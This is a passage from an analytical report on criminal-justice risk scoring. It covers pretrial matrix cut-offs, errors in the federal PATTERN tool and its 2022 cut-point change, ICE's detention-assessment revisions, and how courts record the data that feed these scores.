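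Local outcome rates can change the right cut-off score even when values stay the same. Suppose officials in Fulton County and Pierce County both think a missed hearing is four times as bad as needless supervision, which makes their cut-off a probability of 0.2. At a failure-to-appear score of 2, the rate of missed hearings is 16% in Fulton County and 32.5% in Pierce County. Provided supervision works, Pierce County should therefore supervise people with that score and Fulton County should not. If the two counties copied the same matrix, at least one of them would be acting against its own values. Outsiders therefore need local outcome data as well as the matrix to judge how strict it is.

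### Taking detention out of the matrix

Older matrices could recommend keeping someone in jail. San Francisco's did so directly, and under the New Orleans matrix, people at Level 5 go to a detention hearing. APPR now tells courts to leave detention out of the matrix because state and federal law determine whom a court may detain, and a judge should make that decision after a hearing that gives the defendant due process. The judge uses the matrix only after deciding on release, to help choose conditions. APPR calls these conditions "presumptive" rather than recommended because they are a starting point from which the judge can depart.

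Courts don't have to adopt the new design. In 2020, Lum and colleagues reported that San Francisco was still using the older version.

The new design makes it harder for a judge to jail someone on the basis of two scores alone. It also removes the matrix, which outsiders could inspect. A defendant in San Francisco could look up which scores led to a recommendation against release. APPR still expects PSA results to inform judges' decisions, and a judge who considers the scores when deciding on detention has to choose a cut-off. That cut-off is not recorded in any matrix, and two judges in the same courthouse may choose different ones.

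### PATTERN's published mistakes

Cut-offs also affect people after conviction. The Federal Bureau of Prisons uses PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) to estimate whether prisoners will return to crime. Congress required such a tool in the First Step Act of 2018, which lets eligible prisoners earn credits toward leaving prison early. PATTERN has separate points for men and women, and for each sex it has one scale for general recidivism and another for violent recidivism. General recidivism means any arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, apart from most traffic offenses. Violent recidivism means an arrest for a violent act.

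The points and the cut-offs, which the government calls cut points, are public. *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, lists both. The cut points sort people into minimum, low, medium and high risk. Each person gets a general and a violent category, and the higher one counts.

The line between low and medium matters most. Eligible prisoners below it can earn 15 days of credit instead of 10 for every 30 days. They can also generally use the credits to move early to supervised release, home confinement or a halfway house, whereas prisoners above the line must petition the warden to do so.

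The Justice Department announced PATTERN in July 2019 and revised it after public comments. The bureau has used three versions since then.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | January 2020 | Dropped age at first arrest and other factors likely to widen racial differences |
| 1.2-R | Fully in use by June 2021 | Corrected mistakes in the points but kept the old weights |
| 1.3 | May 2022 | New weights from corrected data, and new cut points on the general scales |

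Two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, found the mistakes in late 2020 while working through the developers' data and code. Their findings appear in the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). For three items, the points the department published differed from those the developers had tested. On the violent scale for women, for instance, criminal history could add as many as 20 points when the correct maximum was 10. One published cut point was also wrong. Men with 9 or 10 points on the general scale were minimum risk in the public table but low risk in the developers' analysis.

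The consultants found deeper problems in the data behind the weights. The developers had counted joining a program as completing it, and each day of work in the federal prison industries as a separate completed program. When the consultants corrected the data and re-estimated the model, 37 of the 60 weights changed.

They then compared the old and corrected scoring for everyone in custody on November 28, 2020. About 11% of men and 10% of women changed risk category. Among men, 2,337 moved from low risk to medium or high, and 2,793 moved from medium to low. In total, the corrections moved 5,130 men, or 4.2%, across the most important cut-off, the one between low and medium risk.

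For a year, the published table differed from the one the developers had tested, so anyone could have followed it exactly and still calculated the wrong score for a prisoner. Checking the arithmetic could not reveal the difference. The bureau then used version 1.2-R, with weights based on the faulty data, until May 2022.

The consultants later found another mismatch. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) reports that the bureau was counting people as enrolled in a high-school equivalency program if staff had assigned them to it but they had not yet started. The developers of version 1.3 had not counted these people as enrolled. The difference affected 9.7% of the men the bureau released in fiscal year 2018.

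### The new cut points of 2022

When the department introduced version 1.3, the attorney general also raised the cut-off between low and medium risk on the general scales. Men now count as low risk up to 39 points and women up to 38. The cut-offs on the violent scales did not change. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022), the change to the general scales was meant to allow more people to earn credits, reduce racial differences and keep the public safe.

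The department estimated the effect by applying the old and new cut-offs to people released in fiscal years 2016 and 2017. The table shows the share rated minimum or low risk on the general scale.

| Group | Old cut points | New cut points |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 44.0% | 55.2% |
| White men | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| Black men | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| Hispanic men | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Native American men | 21.7% | 33.8% |
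| Asian men | 70.0% | 78.9% |
| All women | 78.3% | 83.2% |

About 11% of men and 5% of women therefore crossed the cut-off, although their records had not changed. Some of the men did not benefit because they were still at medium or high risk on the violent scale. But only 4.5% of men in the 2018 release group were below the cut-off on the general scale and above it on the violent scale. The new cut-off probably moved more men into the favorable group than the corrections to the formula had moved in both directions combined.

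The racial gap narrowed less than the department's summary suggests. Under the old cut-off, a white man was 1.76 times as likely as a Black man to be at minimum or low risk. The department gives the new ratio as 1.42, but the percentages in the same table work out to 1.51.

The cost rule lets us estimate how the department weighed the two mistakes. In its figures for the new general scale, 32.7% of low-risk men and 62.9% of medium-risk men returned to crime. If the rate rises steadily with the score, the rate at the cut-off between the two groups lies between those figures. A cut-off in that range implies that missing a future arrest is between 0.6 and 2 times as bad as wrongly keeping someone above the cut-off.

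On the violent scale, the rates were 9.2% for low-risk men and 20.2% for medium-risk men. By the same calculation, the cut points imply that missing a violent arrest is about four to ten times as bad as wrongly keeping someone above the line. It makes sense to worry more about violence, but the department did not state either ratio. It also had aims other than balancing these two mistakes, so officials may not have had these ratios in mind.

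### What the same line means for different people

With the new cut points, 28% of the men released in 2018 who did not return to crime within three years had a medium or high rating on the general scale. Of the men who did return to crime, 31% had a minimum or low rating. For women, the figures were 10% and 64%. The gap arises mainly because fewer women returned to crime, 31% compared with 48.5% of men, so more of them scored below the cut point for a medium rating. It is not a sign that the department was much more lenient toward women, because women with a low rating returned to crime about as often as men with one, 34.6% against 32.7%, and the rates for medium ratings were also close. A similar cost ratio can therefore produce very different error rates in two groups.

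The same score also corresponds to different rearrest rates across racial groups. In the U.S. Department of Justice's 2022 figures, the general scale overestimated the risk for Black and Hispanic men by 2 to 3 percent compared with white men, and for Black women by 6 to 7 percent compared with white women. It underestimated the risk for Native American men by 14 to 15 percent. If the standard is the probability of rearrest, a single cut-off at 39 points is therefore slightly stricter for Black men than for white men. The department acknowledged that moving the cut-off would not directly correct these differences.

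PATTERN counts an arrest as a failure even if it never leads to a conviction, so any bias in whom police arrest affects its results. The bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 to collect data on convictions instead. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), nobody yet knew when those data would be ready or whether they would work.

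Version 1.3 was still the most recent in January 2026, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Federal Prisons*. The latest review of the tool at that time, from August 2024, had found that the overestimate for Black men and women had grown, while the one for Hispanic men had shrunk.

The auditors also found that the department's duty to report to Congress each year on the First Step Act had expired in 2025. The department had explained the new cut points in one of those reports in 2022. A separate provision requires the department to review PATTERN every year and publish the results. In September 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to oversee the credits, but no change to the tool or its cut points.

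## Local rules, software versions and removed options

Besides setting its matrix, a county or agency that adopts a risk tool lists charges that override the scores, chooses which recommendations the software can give and installs a particular version of the software. These settings and rules, the tool's local configuration, can change what happens to a person whose scores stay the same. On June 5, 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its detention tool so that it could no longer recommend releasing anyone. The release rate fell by about half.

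### Charges that override the scores

San Francisco added several rules to the PSA during its 2016 and 2017 trial, and Lum and colleagues set them out in full. After calculating the scores and the violence flag, staff checked whether a charge exclusion applied, which would bypass the matrix. A defendant went straight to "Release Not Recommended", the strictest level, if police had booked him on one of eleven kinds of charge, including murder, robbery and escape. Attempting one of these crimes also counted, as did missing court in such a case. The same rule applied to anyone extradited to face the current charge, and to anyone with both a violent charge and a violence flag.

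If no exclusion applied, staff looked up the scores in the matrix and then checked for an automatic increase. A second list of charges, including arson and misdemeanor stalking, raised the recommendation by one level. A violence flag also raised it by one level when the current charge was not violent.

A third list determined which charges counted as violent. The PSA's points table gives 2 violence points for a current violent offense but doesn't list the offenses that qualify, so San Francisco used an extensive list written for California.

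If police had booked our defendant on a charge from that list instead of a nonviolent one, he would get 2 violence points for the charge, 1 more because he is 20, and 1 for his misdemeanor conviction. The total of 4 is enough for a flag. His two main scores would not change, because neither uses the current charge. The table assumes that the charge is not on any other list in either city. Its last column shows the same defendant a year older.

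| | Nonviolent charge, aged 20 | Violent charge, aged 20 | Violent charge, aged 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-to-appear score | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| New-arrest score | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Violence points | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Violence flag | No | Yes | No |
| San Francisco | Release with court reminders | Release Not Recommended | Release with court reminders |
| New Orleans | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 2 |

In San Francisco, the flag moves him from the lowest of four levels to the highest. In New Orleans, it raises the recommendation by only one level, from Level 2 to Level 3 of five.

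His age matters even more here than it did for the new-arrest score. Turning 21 lowers his violence score by only 1 point, but that removes the flag and the recommendation against release that came with it.

Anyone with the PSA's public tables and California's list could work out every score in this example, but they would also need a city's local rules to work out its recommendation. With those rules, the recommendation is easy to predict. Lum and colleagues wrote a program that applied San Francisco's rules to 1,916 assessments from the trial. Its results matched the staff's records on exclusions in 99.4% of cases, and on automatic increases in 99.7% of the cases without an exclusion.

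APPR has since replaced these fixed steps with what it calls additional guidance. In its sample version, a person charged with a serious violent felony "may be placed" at the highest release level regardless of their scores, and officials should "consider" raising the level by one for a violence flag. This lets a judge avoid a result that makes no sense, such as treating our defendant so differently at 20 and 21. It also means a defendant with a complete copy of the rules could not be sure which level to expect.

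### The immigration detention tool

ICE detains people whom the government is trying to deport. The law requires it to hold some of them, but officers can release others while their cases continue. Since early 2013, officers across the country have used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to help them decide. It combines database records with answers from an interview, and rates a person's danger to the public and risk of flight each as low, medium or high. A table converts the two ratings into a recommendation.

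The RCA originally had four possible outputs: release, detention with the option of paying a bond, detention without bond, and "supervisor to determine", which leaves the question open. A supervisor makes the final decision in every case.

The formula was secret until Evans and Koulish published it in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). The requests for records began in 2011 and took more than six years. When the researchers asked for the scoring rules in 2014, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, replied that it had no such records, although officials had already described the tool to Congress. The researchers sued with the help of pro bono lawyers. The two sides signed a settlement the day before Donald Trump took office in January 2017, and the researchers then had to press the department to comply.

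They eventually received more than 1,700 pages of rules, memos and training materials, along with summary results for 1.4 million assessments. They had also asked for the evidence behind the risk factors and their weights, but received none.

### Nineteen versions

The records contained 19 versions of the algorithm. Most of the differences were small, but ICE made major changes in January 2014 and February 2015.

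In the 2014 revision, ICE raised the severity of possessing a drug other than marijuana from low to moderate, which increased the value of a recent conviction from 2 points to 4. It also lowered the highest total that counted as a low risk to the public from 4 points to 3. For a person whose only record was one such conviction, either change alone would have left the risk level at low, but together they raised it to medium.

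ICE told its field offices that the revision would bring the tool closer to the decisions supervisors were already making, so supervisors would need to override it less often. They had overridden a quarter of its recommendations in early 2013. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had checked whether people with low ratings went on to commit crimes. After such a revision, a fall in overrides could simply mean that the agency had adjusted the tool to match its supervisors' decisions.

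In February 2015, ICE rewrote the flight-risk scale to follow the Obama administration's deportation priorities. Anyone who had entered without authorization after January 1, 2014, now received 14 points, and 9 were enough for a high rating. Recent arrival isn't evidence that someone will flee, though it may be a reason to give a case priority. ICE also removed several factors with a more obvious link to flight, such as whether the person had previously fled or broken the terms of a bond.

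ICE also changed the recommendations. The table below, from Evans and Koulish, covers people whom the law did not require ICE to detain.

| Danger to the public | Flight risk | From 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain without bond |
| Medium | High | Detain with bond | Detain with bond | Detain without bond |
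| High | Low | Detain with bond | Detain with bond | Detain without bond |
| High | High | Detain with bond | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |

By 2015 the tool no longer recommended bond for anyone. In a court filing, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) used ICE's own data to date the change to about the same time. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* quotes a statement that the tool could still make recommendations on bond after 2017. The rules and the data are better evidence than the statement, but most people outside the agency had only the statement.

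While some revisions were harsher, the 2015 version stopped counting most traffic offenses, including driving without a license. Under the previous version, two such offenses within five years were enough for a medium danger rating, even in states where people without legal status could not get a license.

Evans and Koulish also found what appears to be a plain coding error. Congress made violating a protection order a ground for deportation but not for mandatory detention, yet the software treated it as a ground for both. The researchers think the error may have led ICE to hold thousands of people without bond. A lawyer who knew the statute could not have spotted it, because ICE did not show the tool's results to detainees, their lawyers or the immigration judges who reviewed detention.

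### The change of June 5, 2017

The released rules predate the RCA's best-known change. On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release, leaving only detention and referral to a supervisor. Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018) quoted the official explanation that ICE wanted to align its process with an executive order on border security. That article and NYCLU both described the tool as recommending detention for everyone, which was close to the truth, though some people were still referred to a supervisor.

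Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect with a regression discontinuity in time, a method that looks for a sudden jump on the date of a change. People whom ICE processed in the days before June 5 should have been much like those it processed in the days after, and a gradual shift in arrests or attitudes would not make the release rate drop overnight. Comparing 2016 with 2018 would not have worked well, because a new president had taken office and ICE may have been arresting different people.

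If t is the number of days since the change and r(t) is the release rate, the effect is

τ = r(just after t = 0) − r(just before t = 0).

The release rate, including release on bond, fell from about 10% just before to 5% just after, so τ is about −5 percentage points. The RCA handled between 350,000 and 450,000 people a year, according to Evans and Koulish. At that volume, a lasting drop of this size would mean roughly 17,500 to 22,500 fewer releases a year.

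The method assumes that nothing else affecting release changed on the same day, but ICE also changed the software to cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. After June 5, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Hausman acknowledges that the data cannot separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of simultaneous changes to the flight-risk scores. The estimate therefore covers the combined effect of all the changes.

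The study's abstract attributes the drop to the loss of the release recommendation, but fewer referrals may also have contributed a good deal. In early 2013, according to Evans and Koulish, the tool recommended release for only 0.8% of people, while supervisors released 10%. Most of those releases must therefore have come from cases in which the tool had recommended something else or made no recommendation. If that was still true in 2017, taking the open cases away from supervisors could have mattered as much as removing the release recommendation. But ICE had changed the tool several times by then, so the 2013 figures are only suggestive.

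The change had an effect because of how officers responded to the tool's recommendations. Before June 2017, they overrode well over half of its release recommendations but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Suppose the tool recommends release for ten people and officers override six of those recommendations. Four people go free, whereas almost none would if the tool had recommended detention for all ten. A release recommendation could therefore be a person's only realistic chance of release, even though officers usually overrode it.

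Officers resisted the tool slightly more often after the change, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may follow the tool so closely because, unlike judges, they answer to superiors. The effect might therefore be smaller in a criminal court. However, Hausman cites research by Albright on criminal bail, where changes to a tool's recommendations also had large effects.

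The effect on people with low ratings could be much larger than the national average. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports figures from a lawsuit over ICE's New York City office, which released about 47% of people with low risk ratings between 2013 and June 2017, and 3% between June 2017 and September 2019. ICE denied ever having a "No-Release Policy". The figures compare long periods, so they cannot show how much of the fall the software caused. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) found that, nationally, ICE was holding nearly everyone without bond by 2019, whatever their rating.

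Reuters reported the change in June 2018, a year after it took effect. ICE had made a major change in detention policy by editing a program. Even if ICE had published the older scoring rules, nobody outside the agency could have detected the change from them.

### What the inspector general found

Some offices did not complete the assessment for most of the people they detained. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarizes a June 2024 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, which found that ICE did not complete the assessment for 79,977 of 244,376 detained people (33%) in fiscal year 2023, down from 43% the year before. The Newark and New York offices completed all of their assessments, while Houston completed 31% and Denver 25%. Officers in places like Houston told the inspectors that each field office could "do things their way".

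The office ICE had assigned to oversee the tool closed in January 2017, and nobody took over its work. ICE changed the tool five months later.

The inspector general was mainly worried that ICE might release dangerous people. Over two years, ICE released 11,754 people whom the tool had recommended for detention, about 3% of all such recommendations. In a sample of these cases, 71% lacked a sufficient written justification. But only 328 of the 11,754 were rated high for danger to the public. Nearly all the rest were rated high for flight risk, and Koulish and Evans found that most people with that rating got it automatically because they were in a fast-track deportation process. Releasing someone against a tool's recommendation is weak evidence of a mistake when the tool recommends detention for almost everyone.

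ICE agreed to write a formal policy for the tool and to put an office in charge of it. The inspector general has closed the recommendation about the policy, but the one about the office remains open.

### The tool's present role

It is unclear whether ICE has ever restored the release recommendation. The New York lawsuit ended in a 2022 settlement that required a fair, individual decision in each case. In March 2025, the lawyers who had brought it returned to court. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* summarizes their claim that the New York office released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. A federal judge later ordered ICE to comply and kept it under monitoring, according to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, a statement by The Bronx Defenders, one of the groups that brought the case. New York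 was also one of the two offices that completed every assessment in 2023, so filling in the form each time evidently did not guarantee a real chance of release.

The tool has since become less important for another reason. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants* records that ICE issued new guidance in July 2025 on its legal authority to detain. If the law requires detention, a risk rating has little influence. Montoya-Galvez (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*, reported that a federal appeals court in New York rejected the government's policy of mandatory detention for many immigrants on April 28, 2026, including some who had lived in the country for years. Officers again have a choice about whether to detain people protected by such rulings, and the RCA's settings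 could matter again in those cases.

### The case for local tailoring

Not every user of a tool should have the same configuration. For pretrial tools, the strongest reason is legal. APPR's *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework* explains that states differ on whom a court may detain before trial. Some give everyone a right to release except people facing charges that can carry the death penalty. In those states, a national list of exclusions that included robbery would recommend detaining people whom judges have no power to detain. Procedures vary too, and APPR expects that no two places may make the same decisions in the same order, even within one state.

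Differences in staff and values affect a county's other rules as well as its matrix. A rural county with one pretrial officer cannot copy a city's rules for weekly meetings. If its residents are more willing to accept some missed hearings, there is no technical reason to overrule them.

These reasons for local rules are much weaker for ICE, whose field offices all apply the same federal immigration law. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that some field offices automatically detained people arrested for drunk driving, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE had introduced the RCA partly to make such decisions more uniform, but it told staff that the tool did not replace local guidance on bond. ICE could therefore treat two people with the same record differently because it had arrested them in different cities, even though neither the law nor residents' values accounted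 for the difference.

Tailoring also works better when the people affected by the rules can see them. A county's residents can vote out officials whose exclusion list they think is too harsh, but only if they know what is on it. San Francisco's rules were specific enough for outsiders to reproduce almost every recommendation and to argue about whether a flag should move a 20-year-old from the lowest level to the highest. Hausman draws a similar lesson from the ICE case, suggesting that agencies should be as open about policy changes they make through software as about any others.

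## How the input data are recorded

The PSA's formula adds 2 failure-to-appear points for one missed hearing in the past two years. Someone first has to find a record of the missed hearing and decide whether it counts. Every court must use the official definitions, but these leave some choices to courts and their staff, so the same history can produce several different scores.

### What counts as a yes

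The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), has a blank next to the factors where each court writes in the databases its staff will search. APPR also expects courts to add their own guidance on unusual cases. Staff use official records of a person's adult life and ignore anything the person tells them. They should not score anyone while the statewide database or the FBI's national database is down.

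A missed hearing is recorded as a failure to appear only if the court responded, for example by issuing a warrant. It doesn't count if the person was in jail at the time or if the court withdrew the warrant the same day. It does count if the court withdrew the warrant a day later, if the person was in the hospital, or if nobody can show that the summons arrived. Staff can tell the judge about such circumstances, but the score stays the same.

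A prior sentence to incarceration, worth 2 new-arrest points, means a single sentence of at least 14 days, based on the length the judge imposed rather than the time the person served. A 20-day sentence counts even if the person left after 10 days, but three ten-day sentences imposed on the same date do not. A two-year prison term also doesn't count if the judge suspended it and never activated it.

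Courts following the same manual also differ on when a case is over. Suppose our defendant had pleaded guilty to his misdemeanor but was free and awaiting his sentence when police arrested him again. A court that treats the plea as the end of the case records a prior conviction, and his new-arrest score is 3, as before. A court that waits for the sentence records a pending charge instead, which is worth 3 points rather than 1 and raises his score to 4.

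### Different rules for the same points

The definitions have changed. Under Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018), a missed hearing counted only if the court issued a warrant for the person's arrest. Under the 2022 manual, it also counts if the court issued a new summons, which is a milder response. A missed hearing is also now counted once per case instead of just once, so a person who misses a hearing for two cases gets two failures to appear.

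According to APPR's *PSA Scoring Manual: New Edition* (2022), courts that had already tested the PSA on local data could keep the April 2020 rules instead of adopting the 2022 rules. Two courts can therefore publish the same points but score people under different editions of the rules.

Local instructions also vary. Utah Courts' *A Guide to Manually Calculating a Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2018) told staff to look for convictions in both Utah's court records and the FBI database, but to look for missed hearings only in Utah's records, so a hearing missed in Idaho would not have counted. Staff also left out warrants that a court had later cancelled, most of which count under the 2022 manual. New York City has a different tool, and CJA (2026), the agency that runs it, counts several warrants issued on one day as one.

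Even published studies can leave the definition of a pending charge unclear. The old definition uses the date of the offense, and the new one uses the date of the arrest. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County*, still give the old definition for an Oregon county that adopted the tool in 2023. Severson and Ferguson (2024), in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, use the old wording in one table and the new wording in another. The old wording may only be an outdated label, but readers cannot tell which definition the staff applied.

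### One missed morning

Suppose our defendant missed one court date last year. He was due in court that morning for two cases, the misdemeanor he was convicted of and another that prosecutors later dropped. The court issued a warrant. The table shows four ways staff might record this history. The last column uses the New Orleans matrix.

| What staff find and count | Failure-to-appear points and score | New-arrest points and score | Recommendation |
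|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the conviction nor the missed hearing | 0 points, score 1 | 2 points, score 2 | Level 1 |
| The conviction only | 1 point, score 2 | 3 points, score 3 | Level 2 |
| The conviction and one failure to appear | 3 points, score 4 | 4 points, score 3 | Level 3 |
| The conviction and two failures to appear | 5 points, score 5 | 5 points, score 4 | Level 4 |

Finding the missed hearing raises the defendant's failure-to-appear score from 2 to 4. Counting that hearing once for each case, as the 2022 manual requires, raises the score to 5. The same conduct could put him at any of the first four of New Orleans' five levels, even if the arithmetic is correct.

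In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which used the PSA only for felony cases, Severson and Ferguson found at least one failure to appear in the past two years in 36% of 22,387 cases. Of the four factors in the failure-to-appear score, this one had the strongest correlation with missing court again. A county therefore has good reason to give it so many points, but those points also make an error in recording it more damaging than an error in most other factors.

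### Arrests with no recorded outcome

An arrest record is of little use for scoring unless it also shows how the case ended. For *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022*, Goggins and DeBacco (2024) asked the officials who run each state's central database what share of arrests had a final outcome on file. The average was 73%. State figures ranged from 17% in Mississippi, where officials blamed problems such as untrained court clerks and illegible handwriting, to 98% in Iowa. The four states that use the PSA statewide also differ widely.

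| State | All arrests with a recorded outcome | Arrests in the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 55% | 23% |
| Arizona | 73% | 37% |
| Utah | 79% | 70% |
| New Jersey | 91% | 96% |
| National average | 73% | 65% |

Some recent arrests have no outcome because the case is still open, but New Jersey has recorded outcomes for 96% of arrests, which suggests that open cases need not leave a large gap. Lost paperwork and delays also contribute. Twenty-seven states together had more than 4.2 million court outcomes waiting to be entered, and in 11 states at least a quarter of the outcomes received could not be linked to an arrest. The percentages may overstate how complete the records are, because most states count an arrest as complete even if only one of its charges has an outcome.

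Pretrial staff can often fill a gap by searching their own state's court records, so the survey overstates how much they miss about local cases. They have fewer ways to fill gaps in another state's records.

APPR's rules for unclear records mostly favor the defendant. If staff cannot tell whether an out-of-state charge is pending or ended in a conviction, APPR tells them to leave it out. If they cannot tell whether a conviction was for a felony or a misdemeanor, they generally record a misdemeanor. If they cannot tell whether it was violent, they record it as nonviolent until they learn more. Utah took a more cautious approach in its guide, which instructed staff not to complete a PSA if the FBI database response was unclear.

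Leaving out doubtful entries protects people from points they may not deserve. It also means that a low score can come from either a clean record or an incomplete one, and the judge cannot tell which from the score alone. A conviction in Iowa is also more likely to count than the same conviction in Mississippi.

Poor records also make the tool harder to test. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) set out to test the PSA across New Mexico, starting with 53,268 potential cases from six judicial districts. Only two districts had jail and court data reliable enough for the main analysis, which left 10,872 cases. Race was missing for 64.6% of the sample, so the researchers could not check whether the scores were equally accurate for different racial groups.

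### How often two people agree

Staff can also read the same file differently. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, considers such differences inevitable when staff score a tool by hand. It lists heavy workloads and data-entry errors among the causes.

Kennealy (2018), in *Are Pretrial Services Officers Reliable in Rating Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools?*, measured how often raters' scores differed on another pretrial tool, Ohio's seven-item ORAS-PAT. Two supervisors rescored 103 cases that 21 officers in one county had already scored. For each item, the officer and the supervisor agreed in more than 90% of cases, but they agreed on the total score in only 74.5%. They put the person in the same risk category in 83.3% of cases, so about one defendant in six would have had a different category with a different rater.

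Small disagreements add up. If disagreements on the seven items were independent of one another, the chance of agreeing on all of them would be the product of the seven agreement rates:

0.971 × 0.961 × 0.971 × 0.922 × 0.961 × 0.922 × 0.990 ≈ 0.73.

That is close to the 74.5% Kennealy found for the total. Many totals can therefore be wrong even when the accuracy rate for each factor is high.

The PSA may do better because it requires no interview, whereas several of Kennealy's items depended on one. But his method could also hide errors. The supervisors worked from the officers' own notes, so they would probably have missed anything an officer failed to write down.

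### Who checks the answers

Arnold Ventures requires courts to calculate the PSA by computer, which removes arithmetic mistakes. But a computer cannot detect whether a clerk has misread a warrant, as APPR acknowledges in *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*. Some courts let the software fill in factors from other databases. This saves time, but a faulty connection can give wrong answers for one person after another. Software can also miscalculate, as it did for a time with a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

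APPR advises courts to have a reviewer rescore a selection of cases, record each assessor's accuracy on every factor, and bring in an independent expert to check the reviewer's work. Staff who find an error should correct the record and send the new report to everyone who received the old one. A court that follows this advice will know how often its staff get each factor right, which outsiders cannot work out from the points table.

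Texas has a similar check on the records themselves. State law requires the Texas Department of Public Safety to monitor whether local authorities submit their arrests and case outcomes, and to report on it every year, according to the department's *Reporting Compliance in the Computerized Criminal History System* (2026). A defense lawyer could use these reports to decide which counties' records to distrust.

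### Charges that did not lead to conviction

A complete, correctly copied record can still be a poor guide to what someone did. The PSA uses the charge on which police book a person into jail, before a prosecutor has reviewed it. Lum and colleagues studied how much this matters in San Francisco, focusing on overbooking, which means booking someone on more serious charges than the facts support. One of them had seen this as a public defender, and they give the example of an officer who finds one illegal gun and books the person for three.

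The city's public defender had saved scanned copies of its clients' assessments from the trial of the tool in 2016 and 2017. The researchers typed these into a spreadsheet, removed duplicates and incomplete forms, and matched the rest to court records, which left 1,916 assessments. Their program then applied the city's rules twice for each person, first with all the booking charges and then with only the charges that led to a conviction. The two main scores, which don't use the current charge, were the same both times.

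The results cover the 88.3% of assessments, or about 1,690, in which the courts had resolved every charge.

| | Using booking charges | Using conviction charges |
|---|---|---|
| Charge exclusion | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Automatic increase of one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |
| Average recommendation, from 1 (lowest) to 4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Compared with using the conviction charges alone, the recommendation was stricter in 27.4% of cases, or for roughly 460 people. Exclusions, which lead directly to "Release Not Recommended", were more than three times as common.

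Charges that did not hold up triggered an exclusion for 24.5% of Black defendants and 18.1% of others, and a violence flag for 14.5% of Black defendants and 8.2% of others. Yet the share with a stricter recommendation was almost the same, 27.2% for Black defendants and 27.5% for others. This is because Black defendants were more likely to be at one of the top two levels in San Francisco's matrix before staff considered the charge. Someone already at "Release Not Recommended" cannot get a stricter recommendation, so an unsupported exclusion does not change the result.

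The equal shares therefore depend on how strict the matrix is. If San Francisco had revised it to release more people by putting fewer at the top two levels, more Black defendants would have been at levels that an exclusion could raise. The gap in exclusions could then have created a racial gap in recommendations that had not existed before. The judge's copy of the assessment also listed exclusions and flags separately, so they may have influenced decisions even when they did not change the recommendation.

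The researchers compared only Black defendants with everyone else because the court's other racial categories were unreliable. Among people with several arrests whom the court had recorded as Hispanic at least once, on average only 48% of a person's records listed them as Hispanic, and 36% listed them as white.

### How far to trust the 27 percent

Conviction is an imperfect measure of what someone did. A guilty person may be acquitted, and prosecutors often drop a sound charge as part of a plea deal. The study treated defendants who pleaded guilty only in a separate case as having no conviction charges, which could exaggerate the effect. Leaving out these cases lowered the numbers but did not change the overall pattern. Using convictions can also understate the effect, because some inflated charges end in convictions and then look justified. A serious booking charge can become the starting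 point for plea talks, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

The 27.4% measures how often charges that later failed made a recommendation stricter. It does not measure how often police overcharged on purpose, because an officer may have had good reason to suspect robbery on the night of the arrest even if the evidence later supported only theft.

The researchers drew their sample from the public defender's clients in one city and had no data on what judges decided. HRDAG (2020), the research group of Chesa Boudin's co-authors, noted that Boudin had worked for the public defender and had just been elected district attorney when the paper came out. He was hardly neutral, but the case outcomes came from the court's database and the rules came from the city.

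The researchers also checked their program against the original forms, and it reproduced 97.4% of the recommendations. Nearly all the mismatches were in one cell of the matrix, for people with a failure-to-appear score of 5 and a new-arrest score of 4. Under the written rule, anyone in that cell booked for a felony or a violent misdemeanor went to "Release Not Recommended", and everyone else in it went one level lower. Some staff seem to have thought only violent felonies counted. Outside that cell, the program matched 99.5% of the recommendations.

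Staff also disagreed on smaller points. Using a weapon raised the recommendation by one level, and staff applied this rule to some people booked for brandishing an imitation gun but not to others. They were inconsistent about whether carrying a loaded gun counted as using it. A defendant who had the full written rules could not have known which interpretation staff would apply to him.

### The officer's choice of charge

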